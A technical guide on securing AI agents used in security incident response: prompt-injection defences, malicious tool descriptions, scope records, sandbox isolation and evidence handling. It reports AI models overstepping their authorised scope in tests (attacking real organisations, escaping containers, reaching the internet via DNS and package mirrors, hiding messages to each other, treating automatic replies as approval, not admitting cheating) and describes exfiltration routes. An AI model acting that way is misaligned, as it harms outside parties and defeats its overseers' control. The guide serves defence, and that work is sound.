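| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
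|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, none | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |

On AgentDojo, Progent protects agents nearly as well as ActGov and lets them complete more tasks. ActGov's advantage is on AgentDyn, which is closer to incident response because the agent also has to learn from the data which system to examine next. But ActGov lowered task completion by almost 17 percentage points when there was no attack, to prevent attacks that had succeeded in fewer than 9% of cases. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a tool that isolates servers, but hardly for one that searches logs.

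The comparison also favours ActGov because its rules came from half of the attack cases in the same benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks.

Yu and colleagues compared their own system, NOMOS, with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and 0% with NOMOS. The agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS, but with only 16 tasks, this difference between the two systems may be due to chance.

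Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from requests to pay a bill without naming the account to pay, so a policy based on the request could not restrict the recipient. In incident response, an analyst who asks the agent to "contain whatever this email infected" creates the same problem. NOMOS takes its rules from the organisation's written policy, so it could require a known payee however the user phrased the request. But for one of these bills it also refused the legitimate payment, because the correct account appeared only in the untrusted bill.

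None of these benchmarks tests incident response, and each successor's developers ran the comparison with Progent themselves. The low attack rates without a defence come mostly from standard attack texts rather than tailored attacks such as Tenet's.

### Misuse of permitted tools

An attacker can cause harm without making the agent break a rule. NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent the money to another payee already in the customer's history, which the policy allowed. A response agent that is allowed to disable any account involved in an incident has the same weakness. If an attacker tried to log in to FS-1 under an analyst's name, the agent might disable her account.

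Combinations of permitted calls can also be harmful. In a SOC, reading a payroll file and updating an outside supplier's support ticket might both be acceptable, but copying the file into the ticket would leak it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its controls by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker had completely taken over the model. In 609 test cases, 18 attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule for a particular combination of tools. A SOC can similarly send forbidden calls straight to the gateway to check whether its controls work even when the model fails.

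Shi and colleagues also explicitly exclude attacks that affect only the agent's text, such as false summaries.

### Unfamiliar attacks and outdated policies

Narrow tools suit the incidents their designers expected. If the attacker on LT-204 keeps access by authorising a malicious cloud application, isolating the laptop and disabling the employee's account may not end that access. An agent without a tool for revoking the application can only report what it found, leaving an analyst to revoke the application by hand. This is slower, but giving the agent a general shell for such cases would remove the protection that narrow tools provide in all the others. The SOC can build a narrow tool for revoking applications after the incident.

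Strict lists also interfere with ordinary work. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a tool list derived from the task prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that was not on the list. In a small banking test, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a list of known payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80% by blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee. The list had no measured benefit in this test because both models already resisted the attack without it.

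Policies also become outdated. Someone may forget to remove an exception made during an emergency, or may register a new file server as a laptop, in which case the `isolate_host` rule would let the agent isolate the server without approval.

Using a model to write the rules saves work but introduces other errors. In NOMOS, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including those needed to authenticate the user. Automated checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults like this. A well-formed rule can also be wrong. During development, one such rule blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

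Yu and colleagues found that rule by replaying recorded tool calls against the new policy. Before each policy change, a SOC can do the same with calls from closed incidents and review every decision that differs. Progent's comparison of old and new policies can also show whether an edit described as a cleanup permits anything new.

### Tools from third parties

Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through MCP servers. The model reads each tool's description when choosing which to use, so a malicious supplier can put instructions in it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They also describe tool squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. In Progent's ASB test, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names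 and descriptions very close to those of harmless tools.

Suppose the SOC's agent uses an outside service to look up suspicious addresses, and an update adds an instruction to the tool's description to include a full incident summary in every lookup. An agent that complies sends the supplier the names of the infected machines and the employee. A typed parameter that accepts only a network address would prevent this, whereas a check of the tool name alone would not, because the tool is on the allow list.

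The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies, and standard tool descriptions without persuasive language. The SOC can write its own descriptions and have the gateway refuse any tool whose definition has changed since its last review. It should also treat tool results as untrusted text, because they can contain instructions to the model.

A gateway can inspect only the request to a tool and the tool's reply. If a third-party `isolate_host` tool is called on laptop LT-204 and also copies files from it, the policy check will not detect the copying. The SOC can limit the damage by giving the tool credentials that permit only isolation.

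The agent may also have tools that never pass through the gateway. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent's proxy, which sits outside the agent, cannot control built-in functions that bypass MCP. A coding agent adapted for incident response may have a built-in command shell, which the SOC has to disable because the agent could otherwise use it instead of the narrow tools described here.

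## Limiting which systems an agent may touch

The `isolate_host` rule rejects any machine outside the incident's target scope, meaning the systems, accounts and data the agent may touch in that incident. The gateway can enforce this only if someone writes the scope in a form that software can check.

### A scope record for LT-204

A scope record is an entry in the case system that the gateway reads before each tool call. It needs an incident number, a list of assets, the actions the agent may take on each one, a time window and an owner. The analyst on duty might open this one at 3:20 a.m., after the first alert about the laptop:

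```
incident   INC-117, version 1
owner      analyst on duty (deputy: shift lead)
valid      03:20 to 11:20
cap        change at most 4 systems or accounts

asset                 read                       change
LT-204                process, network records   isolate
employee's account    logins on any machine      disable
phishing email        full message               quarantine
fake login domain     the SOC's own records      block for staff
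anything else         no                         no
```

The agent can read more widely than it can act. It can search every machine in the company for logins by the employee's account, since it would otherwise miss the one on FS-1, but it cannot open files on those machines.

Only people can edit the record. When the window closes, the gateway rejects new calls, but any isolation already in place lasts until its timer runs out. An owner who goes off shift hands the record to a colleague. If nobody takes it, the agent keeps its read access and loses its other permissions.

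If a SOC lets an alert create the record automatically, an attacker might influence the scope by triggering an alert that names a healthy server. A record without a human author should therefore give the agent read-only access.

### When the scope exists only in the prompt

Copying the record into the agent's prompt and relying on the model to respect it is simpler but can be unreliable, as several security tests in 2026 showed. In these offensive tests, the testers told models to break into simulated networks and reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

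In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

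In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and noted that none of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. These cases show what a model may do without that instruction. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website during similar tests by the same outside company, Irregular. Reuters reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

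The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set a scope for its agents in their prompt. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

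In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to finish within scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs with the correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that one agent had left behind.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation where no action could reach a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the model's attacks on the simulated makers of software outside the test. Anthropic also ran simulations, with tasks that a model could solve only by leaving the stated scope.

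| Test | Model | What the testers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Claude Mythos 5 | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | Any unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | A completed out-of-scope attack | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | A completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% |
| AISI, simulated | GPT-5.5 | A completed out-of-scope attack | 0% |
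| Anthropic, simulated | Claude Mythos 5 | A severely harmful action | 82% |
| Anthropic, simulated | Claude Mythos 5.1 | A severely harmful action | 33% |
| Anthropic, simulated | Claude Opus 5 | A severely harmful action | 31% |

Anthropic's rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour. Also, a model in a simulation is correct if it concludes that nothing is real, and every harmful run in Anthropic's simulations involved some belief of this kind.

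Clearer instructions make agents much less likely to attack systems they are not allowed to touch. When Anthropic replayed part of a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner to the site that said access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. AISI rewrote its instructions to GPT-6 Astra so that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack outside them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that this happened in 2 of 500 runs. If this second-hand figure is right, the rewrite prevented most of the attacks.

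These percentages don't measure how often a response agent would leave its scope, because a SOC asks its agent to defend the company's own systems and normally uses a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack, and found that the filters on a released model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But Hugging Face found that such filters can also block legitimate work on attack evidence. If a SOC uses a model without them, its conditions are more like those of the tests.

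The reasoning behind the incidents could recur in defensive work. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched. A response agent could make the same assumption about any server its credentials happen to open. Anthropic also gave models software and data tasks that they could finish only by crossing a simulated boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. ASD (2026) describes a case from ordinary use, in which an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place and could not undo the removal.

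An agent that stays within its authorised scope in one kind of work may not do so in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had about half as many serious flags for exceeding its scope as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. In AISI's attack simulations, however, Sol stayed within scope better than Astra.

A SOC cannot rely on the agent to report whether it stayed in scope. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating, which includes out-of-scope actions, attempted it and did not reliably admit it afterwards. Comparing the tool log with the scope record is a better check. It makes sense to state the scope in the prompt as well as enforce it at the gateway, since an agent that has been told its limits will make fewer calls that the gateway has to refuse. The AISI tests did not measure how well an enforced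 scope works.

### When the attack reaches FS-1

At 3:26 a.m. the agent's search for logins returns record 4502, which shows that the employee's account logged in to FS-1. The attack has now spread beyond the scope of INC-117, so the agent has to ask for a wider scope.

1. The agent requests the server's file-access records. The gateway refuses, because FS-1 is not in the scope record.
2. The agent fills in an extension form. It gives the server's inventory number, cites record 4502 and asks to read the file-access records and to be able to isolate the server.
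3. Ordinary code checks that FS-1 exists and that the cited record links it to an asset already in scope. It adds the name of the server's owner and the number of people connected.
4. The analyst who owns the incident grants the read access. To add isolation she also needs the agreement of the server's owner.
5. The case system saves version 2 of the record. The gateway applies it from the next call, and the authorisation server can now issue tokens for FS-1.

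Adding isolation to the record only makes FS-1 a permitted target. The isolation itself still needs approval under the gateway's rule for servers.

While it waits, the agent can isolate LT-204 and disable the account, both of which are in scope. That cuts the attacker's known route to the server, although a session already open from another machine might survive. The agent can also continue to search the central logs. It cannot connect to FS-1 or block the server's address at the firewall. If the analyst does not answer within ten minutes, the request goes to the shift lead, and the agent never treats the lack of a reply as approval.

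In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In the SOC, only a new version of the record should grant permission, and an automatic reply should state that the request is pending.

The agent also needs a way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost access to its target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command failed each time and the model ended up inside an outsider's machine. In replays of another incident, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model then ended the task within four turns of finding its target offline. This evidence comes from one model at one moment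 in one run, but adding a "stop and hand over" tool takes a SOC very little effort.

Waiting for a person slows the investigation, so a SOC may want to grant some extensions automatically. It could let the agent read the records of any ordinary machine that the stolen account has logged in to. The rule should apply only to machines directly linked to the original assets. If it also applied to machines linked to FS-1, and 140 people were connected to that server, it would add 140 computers to the scope. Automatic extensions should not let the agent change machines, because the attacker could then add a healthy server to the scope just by logging in to it.

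### Matching a name or address to one machine

A scope record is useful only if software can work out which machine a log entry refers to, a step known as asset resolution. Network addresses are unreliable for this because many companies assign them to laptops for only a few hours. The address that belonged to LT-204 at 3 a.m. may belong to a colleague's laptop by 9 a.m. An agent that isolates whichever machine has that address would then cut off the colleague.

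Software can avoid this by checking the network's assignment records for the device that had the address at the time of the log entry. From then on, the gateway should use a permanent identifier for that device, such as its number in the endpoint tool. The lookup can still fail if a clock is wrong or a whole office shares one address. If it returns no device or more than one, the gateway should refuse the action and ask an analyst.

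Addresses can also be false. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test on a simulated company network, a router error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network.

Host names are no safer, because a computer often reports its own name. An attacker with administrator rights on LT-204 could rename it "FS-1", and an agent that isolated machines by name might take the real file server offline. An agent can also confuse similar names by accident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company in four runs because a fictional target had almost the same name as a real business, and OpenAI's model entered the wrong website for a similar reason.

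Permanent identifiers depend on the asset inventory, which is often out of date. It may still list a server retired last year or omit a test machine set up last week. The attacker may well be on an unlisted machine. A SOC can compare the inventory every night with the devices that appear in the endpoint tool and on the network. An analyst should handle any unlisted machine, because the agent cannot determine who owns it or what depends on it.

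In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar general advice, asking organisations to make sure they know which systems are connected and who owns them.

### Systems that others share or own

AISI notes that most organisations rely on outside cloud services, including to manage logins. If the attacker copied payroll files to a folder on a large storage service, the agent could block the service's domain, but that would also cut off every employee who uses it for work. The scope record should name the smallest unit that the service can control, such as one user's sessions or one shared folder in the company's own account.

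Cloud servers also appear and disappear within minutes, and an address the company gave up yesterday may belong to someone else today. Before each call, the gateway can check that the server's account number belongs to the company. One of Anthropic's models realised only after breaking into a machine that it sat in an unrelated cloud account. Near the end of the run, the model recognised a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that last point, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. Ordinary code that compares two account numbers would give the same result every time.

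A managed security provider runs one SOC for many customers, and two of them may each have a server called FS-1 at the same internal address. Every scope record therefore needs a customer number, which the gateway takes from the incident and never from the model. If the number is wrong, separate credentials for each customer can still keep the agent out of the wrong customer's systems. The provider should also start a fresh agent for each incident, or the name of one customer's employee may turn up in another customer's report.

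Attackers often use systems that belong to innocent people. The fake login page in the LT-204 case, for example, might be on a small florist's hacked website. The scope record lets the agent block the site only for the company's own staff. The agent must not scan the florist's server or log in to it, even if it finds the attacker's password in the malware and could use it to delete the stolen files. The server still belongs to the florist, and logging in would probably be illegal. An analyst can contact the florist or the hosting company instead.

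Actions on public services can affect people nobody has thought of. One of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's software belonged to a security company unknown to the model. The model then used that company's credentials to enter more of its systems. A response agent should therefore not be able to publish or upload anything outside its own organization, even as part of an investigation.

### Protected systems and a cap on changes

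Some systems are too important for an agent to change in any incident. A SOC can put these on a protected list that overrides every scope record, so that an owner who adds one by mistake does not give the agent access to it. The list might include:

- the service that manages logins, and the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens;
- the log-search system, the endpoint tool's server and the backups, which responders need in order to work;
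- the accounts of analysts and administrators;
- equipment that could injure somebody if it stopped, such as machinery or medical devices.

The check must also cover dependencies. If FS-1 runs on the same physical computer as the backup system, isolating that computer takes both offline, even though only one is on the list. A dependency map will have gaps, so the list should also name shared equipment such as network switches.

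The agent cannot act against an intruder on a system that the protected list bars it from changing. This is a particular risk for backup servers, which are an attractive target for anyone planning to demand a ransom. When the agent asks to change a protected system, the gateway should refuse and immediately call a person, so that staff can isolate the system by hand if necessary.

The cap limits how many systems and accounts the agent can change in one incident. If C is the set it has already changed and k is the cap, the gateway allows a change to x only when

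|C ∪ {x}| ≤ k.

In INC-117, k is 4. Isolating LT-204 and disabling the account use two of the four, and isolating FS-1 would use a third. A second action on LT-204 does not count again, but a laptop still counts after the agent releases it. Otherwise the agent could work through the whole company a few machines at a time, and the gateway's rate limit would only slow it down.

In OpenSec, roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong. At that rate, an agent that made all four permitted changes would make about one mistake per incident. The cap limits the agent to four wrong changes at worst, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgement.

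Counting targets can understate an action's effect, because isolating FS-1 is one change but affects everyone connected to it. The SOC can add a second cap on the number of people affected, using the dry run's figure. It also needs a daily limit across all incidents, and the agent should not be able to open new incidents, because each one would give it a new allowance of changes.

A reasonable starting value for k is the number of changes that was enough in, say, 95% of the SOC's closed incidents. The other 5% will include the worst incidents. If ransomware is spreading through 200 laptops, the agent will reach its cap within seconds, and the attack will continue while somebody raises the cap. The SOC can prepare for this by defining a single emergency action, such as disconnecting one office's network, that the incident owner can order without extending the agent's scope laptop by laptop.

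## Isolating the agent's own computer and network

The gateway and the scope record restrict only the requests that pass through them. A malicious program on the agent's computer could bypass both and connect directly to FS-1 or the attacker's server. Agent isolation means restricting that computer and its network connections so that such direct connections fail.

A response agent handles malicious files, such as the attachment from LT-204, and a file that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it can take over the agent's computer. Without isolation, the attacker could then use the agent's access to the SOC's tools, including its ability to isolate machines and read evidence.

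In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploaded data. The software that opened the file also had access to secrets and tokens, according to the company's longer timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in its technical report on the breach that its agents went from running code on one such machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An agent that opens attachments on the computer where it keeps its credentials has the same weakness.

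### Which connections to allow

The agent's runtime is the computer that runs the software around the model. In a simple layout, it can connect only to the model service and the gateway. The gateway runs on a separate computer and handles all other connections.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Model service | The text given to the model, and its replies |
| Runtime | Gateway | Tool calls and their results |
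| Gateway | Authorisation server | Requests for tokens |
| Gateway | Log-search system and endpoint tool | Calls that have passed the policy check |
| Gateway | Evidence store | Requests to read an item or add a new one |
| Gateway | Analysis service | The number of a file to study, and later a report |

A firewall blocks all other connections. It also controls which system can open a connection, so the runtime can open one to the gateway but the log-search system cannot open one to the runtime.

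If an outside provider runs the model, the runtime needs a route to the internet. Even if an allow list names only the provider's address, an attacker could use that route to send stolen data to their own account with the provider. A proxy can prevent this by removing any other account key from each request and attaching the SOC's. If the model runs in-house, as it did for Hugging Face's investigation, the runtime doesn't need this route.

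Each incident should also have its own runtime. In the customer-support example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, weak separation between environments lets the attacker also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Paths that an allow list can miss

An outbound allow list names the destinations a computer may contact and blocks all others. It can stop malware from fetching instructions and prevent stolen data from leaving, but only if it covers every path out.

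A computer that cannot open web pages may still be able to use DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. If it looks up an invented name under an attacker's domain, the request eventually reaches the attacker's server. The name can contain stolen data, and the reply can contain instructions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security company Check Point demonstrated this in ChatGPT's environment for running code, which blocked web traffic but allowed DNS queries. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

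On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no live internet access used a gap in DNS filtering to question a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI has since restricted DNS queries to a short list. A runtime that contacts only an in-house model service and the gateway does not need DNS, because the SOC can enter both IP addresses in the runtime's settings.

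Traffic can also leave the network through a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages so that computers do not have to download them from public collections. An agent might use one to install a tool for reading an unusual file format. If the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet on request, the agent can cause outbound traffic even when its own computer has no internet access.

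In the July breach, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through an internal package mirror that the isolation design permitted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the mirror had internet access only so that it could download and install packages. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections, even when one agent tried to connect after taking control of the virtual machine around its sandbox.

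A SOC should assume that the agent might be able to use any connection a permitted service has. The runtime is cut off from the internet only if no chain of permitted connections leads there. OpenAI now applies this rule to high-risk work by barring both direct and indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks.

A SOC cannot follow the rule completely, because its endpoint tool has to communicate with laptops outside the office. Where a chain of connections is unavoidable, the service in the middle should accept only a few fixed kinds of request and never let the caller choose an arbitrary address.

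On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that the package mirror its agents were permitted to use had been compromised earlier. It blocked the known weaknesses and brought a rebuilt mirror online the next day, but by 8 July agents were using the rebuilt mirror to reach the internet. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from the environment. A SOC can avoid the problem by installing the agent's tools in advance, or by copying approved packages to a mirror that has no internet connection.

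Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the mirror to leave each other messages, first in files and later in folder names. METR (2026), which independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, calls the result a shared "message board". In a SOC, a cache that several runtimes can write to could carry planted text from one incident into another. Runtimes should therefore have read-only access to anything they share.

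An allow list that includes a large public platform lets the runtime exchange data with anyone who can publish there. For example, OpenAI's agents sent commands to the compromised Hugging Face machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face, and the machines returned results the same way.

### Two layers that fail separately

After the breach, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which the models used the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, instead of the simpler prompts for research tests. It found that attacks on outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. SANS Internet Storm Center advises scepticism about OpenAI's account, since a story about a model escaping its sandbox advertises the model's abilities. But Hugging Face's separate account supports the main facts of the intrusion.

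However well the agent itself behaves, malware that takes over the runtime has no safeguards, so the isolation has to withstand a deliberate attack.

OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. A SOC could put one set of rules on the machine that hosts the runtime and another on a network firewall, with different administrator accounts. If each layer has a 5% chance of containing a particular gap and the layers are independent, the chance that both contain it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the SOC generates both sets of rules from the same list, one wrong entry creates the same gap in both layers, and the chance stays close to 5%.

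The runtime also must not be able to change either set of rules. On 19 July, agents with stolen administrator access created new entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet.

OpenAI describes its new design without reporting how well it withstands attack. A SOC can test its own isolation by running a nightly program on the runtime that tries forbidden connections, including a lookup of an invented domain name and a request for an unapproved package. If any of them succeeds, the SOC should take the runtime out of service until it closes the gap.

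### Opening the file from LT-204

SANS Internet Storm Center recommends isolating agents that run code as strictly as "detonation environments", where analysts run malware to see what it does. In the LT-204 case, even the agent's runtime is the wrong place to open the attachment, because the runtime can reach the gateway. The work could go to a disposable machine instead:

1. The agent asks the endpoint tool, through the gateway, to copy the attachment from LT-204. The copy goes straight to the evidence store, which gives it a number.
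2. The agent sends that number to the analysis service. The service starts a fresh virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and copies the file into it.
3. The virtual machine opens the file. An imitation of the internet answers any connection attempts, so the malware continues to run and reveals which addresses it contacts.
4. The service records the malware's activity from outside the virtual machine, where the malware cannot easily alter the record. It then writes a report in a fixed format and deletes the machine.
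5. The agent reads the report as untrusted text, because the attacker chose the file names and addresses in it.

Throughout this work, the agent needs only its two usual connections, to the model service and the gateway. The virtual machine must not be able to reach:

- the internet, including DNS and package mirrors, because the malware could download further parts or alert the attacker;
- LT-204, FS-1 or any other company system, because the malware could spread to them;
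- the evidence store, because the malware could alter other items there;
- the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on a cloud server and supplied some to OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

A virtual machine is safer for this than a container, a lighter kind of sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to break out of a container and take over the host. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. Virtual machines can have flaws too, so their host should hold no useful credentials.

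Deleting the virtual machine removes whatever the malware changed on it, but not what the malware saved elsewhere. In a later test run at OpenAI, agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package mirror's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Therefore, nothing from the virtual machine should survive the analysis except the report.

Isolation can also hide what a file does. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine, or needs to download a second part from the attacker's real server, so a report that shows no harmful activity does not prove that the file is safe. If more certainty is needed, a human analyst can run the file in a separate laboratory with a filtered internet connection, though the attacker may notice.

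### Looking things up from inside

A tightly isolated agent cannot ask an outside service whether an address belongs to known attackers, open a fake login page or connect to a laptop in a hotel. Intermediaries can do these things for it, but each intermediary reveals some information or adds a new risk.

| What the agent needs | Intermediary | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of known malicious addresses and files | A local copy that the SOC updates daily | Nothing about the incident, but the lists may be a day old |
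| The latest information on one address or file | A lookup service that accepts only an address or a file's fingerprint | The provider learns what the SOC is investigating, and when |
| The content of the fake login page | A page fetcher on a separate internet line | The attacker's server records a visit |
| A list of programs running on a remote laptop | The endpoint tool, which the laptop contacts itself | A compromised laptop can send false data, and the tool's server becomes a more valuable target |

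The local copy is the safest choice for routine checks, but it will not include a domain the attacker registered an hour ago. The lookup service should accept a file's fingerprint (a short code calculated from its contents) rather than the file itself. If the agent uploads the attachment to a public scanning service, other users may be able to download it and any company information in it.

The page fetcher needs the tightest limits. OpenAI's agents relayed their requests through public services that fetch or screenshot web pages. In the LT-204 case, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to add an employee's payroll number to the end of a link. The SOC can prevent this by having the fetcher accept only an evidence record number and open the link stored in that record, so the agent never writes the address.

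The agent can still leak a little information through its choice of which link to fetch. If an attacker has planted n links, each fetch can reveal up to log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 links. A cap on fetches per incident keeps the total low. Phishing links also often contain a code unique to the recipient, so the attacker may learn from a single visit that somebody is examining that recipient's email.

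### A network for responders

If the attacker takes over the company's login service, or the SOC disconnects the office network to stop ransomware, an agent that depends on either loses its tools. A management network is a separate network that administrators and responders use to control systems. In the LT-204 case, it would connect the gateway, the evidence store, the authorisation server and the firewall controls. It needs its own network equipment and internet line, and responders should reach it from laptops they use for nothing else.

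The management network also needs its own logins. During the July breach, the agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to reach internal systems, and used them to add an outside machine to it. This got them past the network restrictions around the company's code. If a management network accepts ordinary company passwords, an intruder who has stolen one could join it the same way. The agents also took credentials for the company's messaging platform, so responders need another way to talk to each other.

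The agent's runtime should stay outside the management network and reach it only through the gateway. Otherwise, malware that took over the runtime could attack the firewall controls directly.

If the endpoint tool's server is on the office network, disconnecting that network also cuts the SOC off from every laptop. The server should be on the management network or hosted by an outside provider, where LT-204 can still contact it.

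A small company that cannot afford a full second network could start with two dedicated laptops, a mobile internet connection and separate administrator accounts for the firewall and the endpoint tool. With either setup, the SOC should disconnect the company network during an exercise and check that both the agent and a human responder can still isolate a test laptop.

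## Preserving evidence when agents investigate

The SOC's evidence store holds the attachment from LT-204 and everything else responders collect. The company may need these items months later to work out which payroll records the attacker copied, settle an insurance claim or support a prosecution. To rely on them, the SOC has to show where each item came from and that nobody has changed it since. An agent makes this harder because it can alter evidence within seconds of an alert and write convincing findings that no record supports.

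### Originals, copies and custody

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Special Publication 800-86, 2006) sets out the basic method, which is to collect data, examine them with tools, analyse the results and report them.

Responders leave the original unchanged and work on a copy, which they verify by comparing the hashes of the two. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so if the hashes match, the copy is identical to the original.

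Responders usually collect volatile data first, which disappears when a computer loses power, such as the contents of its memory. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the attacking agents ran a VPN program that kept its identity in memory and wrote nothing to disk (Hatagale, *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, 2026). Switching off the machine would have erased that identity.

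The chain of custody is a record of who or what held, copied or changed a piece of evidence, and when. NIST describes it as a log of people. When an agent investigates, the log also has to include the programs that handled each item. NIST asks responders to record every collection step and tool so that another analyst can repeat the work.

The guide is old and includes floppy disks among the places to look for evidence. NIST's *Incident Response* page also lists newer documents on preserving digital evidence and on forensics in the cloud, where a server may exist for only a few minutes.

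A hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was hashed. If malware falsified a log on LT-204 before the SOC copied it, the false log will still have a valid hash. Memory changes constantly, so two captures from the same laptop will have different hashes even if nobody tampered with either.

### How an agent can damage evidence

Opening a file directly on LT-204 may change its recorded time of last access, which could be the only sign of when the attacker read it. An agent with a command shell could open thousands of files in a minute and overwrite all those times. Even turning on extra logging changes the machine, and NIST warns that the change may alert the attacker.

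Restarting LT-204 erases its memory, and rebuilding it from a clean image usually erases the disk as well. Models may tend to restore machines too early, since most of the unapproved actions Barbieri and colleagues found in models' plans were restorations. The gateway can block restarting or restoring a machine until the evidence store holds a verified capture of it. A person should be able to waive this rule, for example to cut the power while ransomware is encrypting files.

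Isolating a computer through the endpoint tool destroys less evidence than shutting it down, because the computer keeps running. However, isolation closes open connections, and some malware deletes itself when it loses contact with its server. NIST leaves the balance between containment and preserving evidence to the organisation's policy and the team's risk assessment.

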